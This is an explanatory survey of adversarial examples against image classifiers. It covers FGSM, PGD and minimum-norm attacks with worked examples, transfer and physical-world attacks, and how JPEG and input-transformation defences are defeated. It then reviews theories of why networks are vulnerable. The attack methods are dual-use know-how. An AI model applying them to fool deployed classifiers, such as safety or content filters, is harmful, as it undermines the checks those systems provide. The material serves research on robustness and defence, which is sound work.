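Suppose a classifier reads only four pixels and computes the score

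f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄ − 1.2.

The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3) shows a cat. Its score, f, is 0.9, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−f), turns into a 71% probability of "cat".

The loss rises as the score falls. FGSM therefore lowers the first, third and fourth pixels, which have positive weights, and raises the second. With ε = 0.12, the new image is (0.38, 0.52, 0.48, 0.18). Its score is −0.18, so the answer is now "dog", and the probability of "cat" is 46%.

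The score fell by 0.12 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 1.08, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it more. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM always finds the perturbation that lowers the score most. Any ε above 0.1 would have changed the predicted class. Moving each of the four pixels up or down by 0.12 gives 16 combinations, and only this one changes the predicted class.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

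### Projected gradient descent

A neural network's gradient changes with the image, so a direction that is right at the start of a large step can be wrong by the end. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, but raising ε to 32 lowered it little further.

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

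1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keeping all values between 0 and 1.
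5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it takes steps that increase the loss.

For the four-pixel cat, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.12, the first two steps lower the score from 0.9 to 0.45 and then to 0. The third step would bring the total change in every pixel to 0.15, so the projection reduces it to 0.12, and the score ends at −0.18. FGSM reached the same point because the gradient of a linear classifier always points the same way. In a neural network, the extra steps usually find errors that a single step misses.

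The "basic iterative method" of Kurakin and colleagues is this loop without the random start. They also built a *targeted* version, which aims for a particular wrong answer. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The targeted version therefore picks the class with the lowest predicted probability for the image and takes steps that raise that probability. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also uses PGD to make the examples for adversarial training.

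### Minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD search for any change within a fixed budget that makes the classifier wrong. A *minimum-norm attack* searches for the smallest change that causes an error and reports its size. From one run of a minimum-norm attack, a tester can work out how many images it would get misclassified at any budget. Szegedy and colleagues used this kind of attack in 2013.

For a linear classifier, the answer is exact. The nearest point on the decision boundary in ℓ2 distance lies straight across from the image, at a distance of |f(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector. For the cat, the weights 1, −2, 2 and 4 have length √25 = 5, so the distance is 0.9/5 = 0.18. The perturbation is

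r = −(f(x)/‖w‖²) · w = −0.036 × (1, −2, 2, 4) = (−0.036, 0.072, −0.072, −0.144).

The minimum-norm perturbation changes the fourth pixel most, because that pixel has the largest weight. FGSM needs an ε of 0.1 to reach the boundary, which gives its perturbation an ℓ2 length of 0.2. The minimum-norm perturbation is shorter, at 0.18, but it moves the fourth pixel by 0.144, so it would exceed an ℓ∞ limit of 0.12.

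*DeepFool* (2015) extends this calculation to neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to where the boundary would be if that were true, and repeats from the new point. Finally, it multiplies the total perturbation by slightly more than 1 so that the image lands just across the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack instead puts both aims into one quantity and minimises it:

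‖x′ − x‖² + λ · max(−κ, Z_y(x′) − Z_other(x′)).

Z_y is the network's raw score for the correct class, and Z_other is its highest score for any other class. The second term falls until a wrong class leads by κ, after which only the size of the perturbation matters. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A larger κ moves the image further past the decision boundary but requires a larger perturbation.

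None of these methods is guaranteed to find the nearest error in a neural network, so the distance they report is an upper limit on the distance to that error.

### Fooling a network the attacker has never seen

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design or different training images. Networks that learn the same task tend to respond to similar patterns, so a change that raises one network's loss often raises the other's. In the four-pixel case, suppose a second classifier trained for the same task has the weights 2, −1, 3 and 3. These differ from the first classifier's weights but have the same signs, so the FGSM perturbation also lowers the second classifier's score by 1.08. An attacker who cannot see a system's weights can therefore train a substitute network, make adversarial examples for it, and send them to the real system. This transfer is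 often only partial, though. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one that had trained on adversarial examples. Examples made for the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, and examples made for the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one.

### Printing and photographing adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when the attacker cannot feed exact pixel values to the classifier. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and cropped the photos automatically. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and did nothing to help the perturbations survive.

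Their measure, the *destruction rate*, is the share of adversarial images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. It counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. Each row below comes from a separate random sample of 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Attack | ε (of 255) | Accuracy on the adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Destruction rate |
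|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

On photos of clean images, accuracy was between 64% and 80%. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the original files but the weakest after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a camera easily disturbs. Among images made by the iterative attacks, those the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence often survived worse, though the researchers had expected them to survive better. At ε = 16, selecting these images raised the destruction rate of the basic iterative method from 40.4% to 60.0%.

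They then applied single transformations to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but none of them undid every example.

### JPEG compression as a defence

These results suggested that compressing every image before classifying it might be a simple defence. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, tested this on the ImageNet validation images with OverFeat, an older network. They attacked each image with FGSM and then saved it as a JPEG at quality 75.

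| FGSM budget (of 255) | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy on the clean images was 58%, so JPEG compression recovered most of the lost accuracy for the smallest perturbations but little of it for the largest. Even the largest were barely visible to an untrained eye.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as JPEG compression does. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them to random positions and added them back to the attacked image. At the smallest budget, this lowered accuracy on attacked images from 23% to 7%. The benefit of JPEG therefore depends on the specific changes it makes. They suggest that an attack moves an image away from the kind of JPEG-compressed images that networks train on, and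 that compression partly moves it back, but they say they do not fully understand the effect.

Rounding probably explains part of why JPEG compression removes small perturbations more effectively than large ones. With a step size of 16, a frequency coefficient of 37 becomes 32 after compression. If an attack shifts the coefficient to 39, it still rounds to 32 and the change disappears. If the attack shifts it to 41, it rounds to 48, so a change of 4 grows to 16. In a greyscale image, changing every pixel by one level shifts the coefficients by about 1 on average, and a ten-level change shifts them by about 10. The standard steps for brightness at quality 75 range from 5 to about 60, so rounding removes most of the smaller perturbation, but much of the larger one remains.

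Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG with four other treatments on ImageNet:

- classifying 30 random crops of the image and averaging the results;
- reducing the number of brightness levels per colour to eight;
- discarding a random half of the pixels and filling in the smoothest image that fits the rest;
- "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

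How well these treatments worked depended on what the attacker knew. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on nearly every untreated image. The network classified 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly after random cropping and 30% to 40% after smoothing or quilting, compared with 76% of clean images. Retraining the network on treated images helped a great deal as long as the attacks still targeted the old network. Once they targeted the retrained network, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels became weak defences, even though the attacker still ignored the treatment. Cropping, smoothing and quilting kept accuracy at up to about 50%.

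In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overcame smoothing and quilting by approximating the usable gradients that these defences lack. They reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. Guo and colleagues had expected both defences to resist even an attacker who knew about them, because both involve random choices and neither has a usable gradient.

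Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested JPEG alone by putting a JPEG step in front of a ResNet-50 and attacking it with PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 70.3% on clean ImageNet images and 65.7% on attacked images when the attacker ignored the compression. It fell to 5.2% when the attacker trained a small network to imitate JPEG and used that network's gradients, and to 0.3% in a longer attack of 400 steps that used a differentiable version of JPEG.

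Räber and colleagues had more success with neural networks that compress images and fill in realistic detail when restoring them. With one of these, CRDR, accuracy at 4/255 was about 36% after a 10-step attack. It fell to 19% after 400 steps, and to 6% when the budget doubled. The realistic detail helped, because the same compressor with this feature turned down scored only 8% in the 400-step attack at 4/255. But CRDR lowered accuracy for every adversarially trained classifier they tested.

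JPEG also stops many gradient-free attacks, which send a system many trial images and use its outputs to find one that fools it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) counts an adversarial example as surviving if JPEG lowers its confidence score by less than 0.05. By this measure, 15% of examples from Square Attack, a gradient-free method, survived, but very few did from two versions of SimBA, another such method. These attacks did not account for compression either.

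### Attacks that allow for the transformation

An ordinary adversarial example can be extremely fragile. OpenAI shows a photograph of a cat that Inception v3 labels "desktop computer" until someone enlarges it by 0.2%, which brings back "tabby cat". To get around this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the transformations in the search. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for the image x′ that maximises

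E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[distance between t(x′) and t(x)].

E stands for the average over random transformations t, such as rotations or added noise. At each step, the program draws new transformations, applies them to the current image, and averages the resulting gradients. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment of the pixels helps under a few transformations and hurts under others, so it mostly cancels out. The remaining pattern works under nearly all the transformations.

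The search also has to push the image further past the boundary. In the four-pixel example, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The attacked cat has a score of −0.18, so noise restores the right answer about 36% of the time. With ε = 0.2 instead of 0.12, the score is −0.9, and noise restores the right answer about 4% of the time.

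Athalye and colleagues made an adversarial version of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target class. They tested every version under 1,000 new random combinations of rotation up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifting, brightening or darkening, and Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. On average, Inception v3 gave the target class 96.4% of the time and the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original images correctly 70% of the time under the same transformations.

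They also 3D-printed two objects in colour, with surface patterns optimised over simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. The network classified a toy turtle as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and as "turtle" in two. The attack was less effective on a baseball, which the network classified as "espresso" in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

A wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation, and some of the resulting images are visibly altered. The method also doesn't guarantee that an example will survive transformations outside the chosen range. The image test included noise but not blur or JPEG compression, so it doesn't show that the images would survive those two. An attacker who expects blur or JPEG compression can add it to the range, using an approximate gradient for JPEG's rounding.

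### Compressing the image before the attack

In all these tests of compression, the attacker alters the image before it is compressed. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) instead compress the image first, perturb the compressed version, and pass it straight to the classifier. The attacker therefore needs no gradient through JPEG.

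Whether images are compressed before or after the attack makes a large difference. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%, much as Dziugaite and colleagues had found. When Evans and colleagues compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy was 8.5%.

They attribute this to compression removing information that supports the correct class. The *margin*, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, shrinks, and the decision boundary moves closer to the image. A perturbation of a given size is then more likely to push the image across the boundary. To check this, they took 100 correctly classified images and classified a grid of points around each. With stronger JPEG compression, fewer of these points were classified correctly and the average margin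 fell.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grid test moves each image before compressing it, while the attack does the reverse. Evans and colleagues also give a mathematical argument based on a limit on how fast the scores can change. Such a limit guarantees that the boundary is at least a certain distance away, but they conclude that it must be within a certain distance.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 23.4% for plain FGSM appears in the text and in the comparison of orders, but the main CIFAR-100 table gives 10.0%, which would shrink the gap from 15 points to less than two. In the same table, compressing first made PGD less effective, with accuracy at 4.7% compared with 0.01% without compression. The gaps are larger on ImageNet, where FGSM left a ResNet-50 with 52.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 32.6% on compressed ones. But the default settings allow a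 perturbation budget of 0.02 for attacks on compressed images and 0.01 for ordinary FGSM. If those settings apply to the ImageNet results, the larger budget could explain much of that gap.

The best evidence comes from six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks, all tested at a stated budget of 8/255. Compressing the images before the attack lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 9 points under FGSM and 4 to 8 points under PGD. Compression alone may account for some of this loss. In the ImageNet tests, JPEG at quality 25 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3% without an attack. The budget also covers only the change made after compression, so the final image can differ from the original by more than 8/255.

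Whether the perturbation comes before or after compression depends on where the attacker can alter the image. If a website recompresses every upload before classifying it, the perturbation comes first, and JPEG can remove a small one that the attacker did not design to survive compression. If the attacker can alter the image after the last compression step, JPEG gives no protection, and heavy compression beforehand may make the attack somewhat easier.

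## Why can a change too small to see alter the output?

Attacks show that misclassified images lie very close to ordinary ones, but not why. Researchers have not settled on one explanation. They have blamed the near-linear way networks add up pixel values, faint patterns in the training images, the size of the region that a network assigns to each class, and the way networks pack many concepts into few neurons.

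### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Researchers had previously thought the networks were too irregular, with outputs that jumped about between the training images.

In a linear classifier with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, such as the four-pixel one that told cats from dogs, a perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If no value may change by more than ε, each term is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. Every term then equals ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

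ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε however many values the image has, but the change in the score can grow with n.

An ImageNet image has 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, as in the panda example. An average value then contributes only 0.00007 to the change in the score, but the total change is about 10.5. If the score starts at 5, a 99.3% probability for the correct class, the attack lowers it to −5.5 and the probability to 0.4%. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel.

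The growth with n depends on the weights. Copying each pixel into a 2×2 block and splitting its weight equally among the four copies quadruples the number of values but leaves the sum of the absolute weights unchanged, so the larger image is no easier to attack at a given ε.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs divides image space into a huge number of small regions. It is exactly linear within each region, and its slope changes only at the borders.

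"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this sensitivity to networks behaving almost linearly. Part of its evidence is that FGSM works even though it treats the network as linear. The paper also reports that as an MNIST image moved steadily along the FGSM direction, each class's score followed a few straight segments, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches rather than small pockets.

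For contrast, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes an attack on a network of radial basis function units, which respond strongly only near a learned point. FGSM caused errors on 55.4% of MNIST images, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. These units generalise poorly, though, and deeper versions that resisted attack were hard to train.

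Near-linearity would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with only 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis network.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) most directly challenges the linear explanation, which assumes that the network is linear between an image and its FGSM version. The paper finds that the two images lie in different linear regions, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

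Crossing borders between regions does rule out the strict version. But the slope may change only slightly at each border, so crossing many of them doesn't show that the score strays far from a straight line. Salvatore and colleagues also object that iterative attacks work better than FGSM, which suggests that the curvature matters. Neither objection refutes the arithmetic, because many tiny contributions can still add up to a large change in a function that bends. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why networks learn weights that give such influence to patterns people can't see.

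### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that networks learn patterns invisible to people because those patterns help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that does so, whether or not people can see it.

They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

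E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose the average of y·f(x) is 0.5. If an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, the feature is still useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature that an attacker can reverse like this *non-robust*.

They also analyse a simple case in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cluster. A version with two independent measurements shows why an accurate classifier can be fragile. Measurement A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and B alone 99.4%.

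The most accurate way to combine measurements A and B is to weight each by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 125. An average cat then scores 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Lowering both measurements by 0.1 takes the score to −5.35. A has hardly changed, so the animal still looks like a cat to people if they can see only A.

To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that all seem to have the wrong label:

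1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. Train a new classifier on the relabelled images only.
5. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should learn nothing useful from them. It learned a great deal:

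| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. On CIFAR-10, guessing would score 10%.

If every dog is labelled "frog", as in the last row, a classifier that learns from the visible content will label ordinary dogs "frog" and score close to zero. It can recognise ordinary dogs only if it learns from the faint changes that made the first classifier label pictures of other things "dog".

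In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered out the fragile patterns. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was accurate on clean images and fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

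If this explanation is right, ordinary test images can't expose the weakness. They contain the same faint patterns as the training images, so relying on those patterns raises a network's score.

### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, including *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), which checked whether the perturbations had also carried faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only features that provably withstand small changes. With randomly chosen wrong classes, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so visible features could account for a good part of the original 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure.) With fixed wrong classes, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so visible features don't explain the 43.7%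 result.

The definition of a non-robust feature also has a loophole, which Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out. If a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile one that predicts nothing, the mixture counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but answer that such mixtures can't explain the experiment, because an attack would flip only the fragile part and the new classifier would learn to attach the robust part to the wrong label.

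Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushed a CIFAR-10 image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping it in the correct class for ten others with the same design. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the freshly trained network 52.1% of the time.

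Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong classes. A network trained on the new kind of example classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, because it had learned the visible content. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% correctly, but it still gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, at 40.4%. Engstrom and colleagues report that their own networks relied more on the fragile patterns, so the balance between visible content and fragile patterns seems to depend on how the attacker makes the examples.

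Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns in the data. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the vulnerability here came from overfitting.

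Eric Wallace suggested instead that the relabelling result arises because the labels pass on what the first classifier had learned, as when one network is trained to copy another's answers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the result holds across different network designs, so the second network must be learning the same features, as they had proposed, rather than copying the first one's weights. They add that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's "bugs" would not remove those.

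*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than directly using non-robust features.

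### Are errors unavoidable in high dimensions?

Another group of explanations starts from the number of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the volume of a typical region lies near its surface, so most points may be close to a decision boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, discuss a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that makes this precise. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with a probability of at least

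1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in image space. If the images were spread evenly over the whole space, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of ℓ2 length 1 is equivalent to changing every value by less than 5 levels out of 255.

Real images are not spread evenly. If all cat pictures fit into a millionth of the space, U is at least a million, and at ε = 1 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the share of the space that each class occupied, using photographs shrunk to several sizes so that only the resolution differed. That share shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, so real images violate the theorem's assumption.

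Adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose, for both standard and more robust networks. The extra distortion a targeted attack needs also shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, how it interacts with the images, or the design of the networks.

### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of images that a *network* places in a class. For a class c, they take all possible images to which the network gives a high probability of being c:

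{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

A class's perceptual manifold can be thought of as the set of images that the network confidently assigns to that class. If the manifold for cats extends almost everywhere in the space of possible images, then every image, whatever it shows, is close to one that the network confidently calls a cat.

Nobody can list the members of this set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it. They start with an image of random values between 0 and 1 and raise the probability of "cat" with gradient steps like those of PGD, but without a perturbation budget. They stop when the probability passes 0.9, then start again from new random values, and collect up to a million images.

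To measure how widely these images spread, they find the variance λⱼ along each of 3,072 perpendicular directions and calculate the *participation ratio*:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 3 when three directions have equal variance, but about 1.04 when one has a variance of 1 and the other two have 0.01. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

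The gap is even larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP's ratio was above 135,000, and a string of random letters gave a similar result to "a photo of a bedroom". Images sampled from all these networks look like noise to people.

Goodfellow and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2014, when they gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise. The network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above 50%.

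Strictly, the set of images that any ordinary network classifies confidently has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network that is 95% sure about one image is also more than 90% sure about every image close enough to it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions. Random noise already spreads almost evenly over all 3,072 directions, so samples that start as noise and change only a little will also spread almost evenly. A ratio near 3,072 is good evidence that confident images lie close to almost any noise image, but it doesn't measure the volume of the whole set.

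### From the size of the set to the distance of an error

A toy model connects dimension with distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the confident set with a filled ellipsoid that extends in only d of the D directions of image space, and place it at random. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is a kind of average radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount that averages 1/6, and each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds that much. In the other d directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

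In the simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. (With the simulation's radii, the formula gives about 11 for the second case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) A squared distance of 50 is an ordinary distance of about 7, which is four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. The toy model therefore shows that the distance shrinks when the ellipsoid extends in more directions, but it doesn't show that errors are close enough for an attack to reach.

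Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 real CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, and their confident sets were farther from random images. The squared distance was about 600 for networks with the lowest ratios and approached zero for those with the highest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

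Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above the 10 or so for natural images. A few of their classes came closer, and samples from these began to look like real objects. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and people can recognise the samples. In one with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise.

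The correlation does not show that a large confident set causes vulnerability. Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer near a training image, which could both raise robust accuracy and shrink the confident set. The link with distance is also nearly true by definition. A network is robust when no image of another class lies within the budget, so we would expect its confident sets to be farther away. Finally, robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while standard ones often give 95% or more, so the fixed 0.9 threshold selects much more extreme images for a robust network.

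An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. The set of images that a network confidently assigned to a given class had a higher dimension in more accurate networks and in those that coped better with corruptions. The researchers measured this by cutting random flat slices of different dimensions through image space and searching each slice for such an image. If a slice of only a few dimensions usually contains one, the set must be very large. All ten CIFAR-10 classes had an effective dimension above 3,000, which agrees with the later measurement.

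The two studies use different methods and definitions of robustness, so their findings may both be correct. Together they suggest that the size of the confident set does not determine how reliable a network is in general. To test this directly, researchers could train networks to have smaller confident sets without using adversarial examples, then measure their robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained with the aim of making its confident set smaller.

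### Features that share neurons

The newest explanation comes from work on how networks store concepts. Here a "feature" is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the word for a function of the image. One direction might stand for fur and another for wheels. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

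Overlap causes interference. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. When the next layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ).

The added sum is usually small because an ordinary image activates few features, but an attacker can activate many at once. If feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising those 50 by 0.1 each adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for j, even though nothing in the image shows j. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

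In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this first in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when each one is rarely active. The more features they packed in, the more vulnerable they were, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

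Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs using a small number of active features, on several ResNet-18s. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but a robust network's outputs might also be easier to approximate because the network discards fine detail. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network more robust.

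Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the perturbation itself. Their toy network receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m numbers and picks the class with the most evidence. The correct answer is always computable, so they can tell a real error from a perturbation that has changed the true class. The perturbation that moves the answer most effectively from class s to class t is proportional to

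Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions average 0.

When m equalled k, every class had its own direction, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any tested budget. The toy networks also reproduced the transfer of attacks from one network to another. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the evidence for different classes was unrelated and networks arranged their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

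The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of vision transformers and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but the narrowing cut accuracy on unaltered images to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, that accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16.

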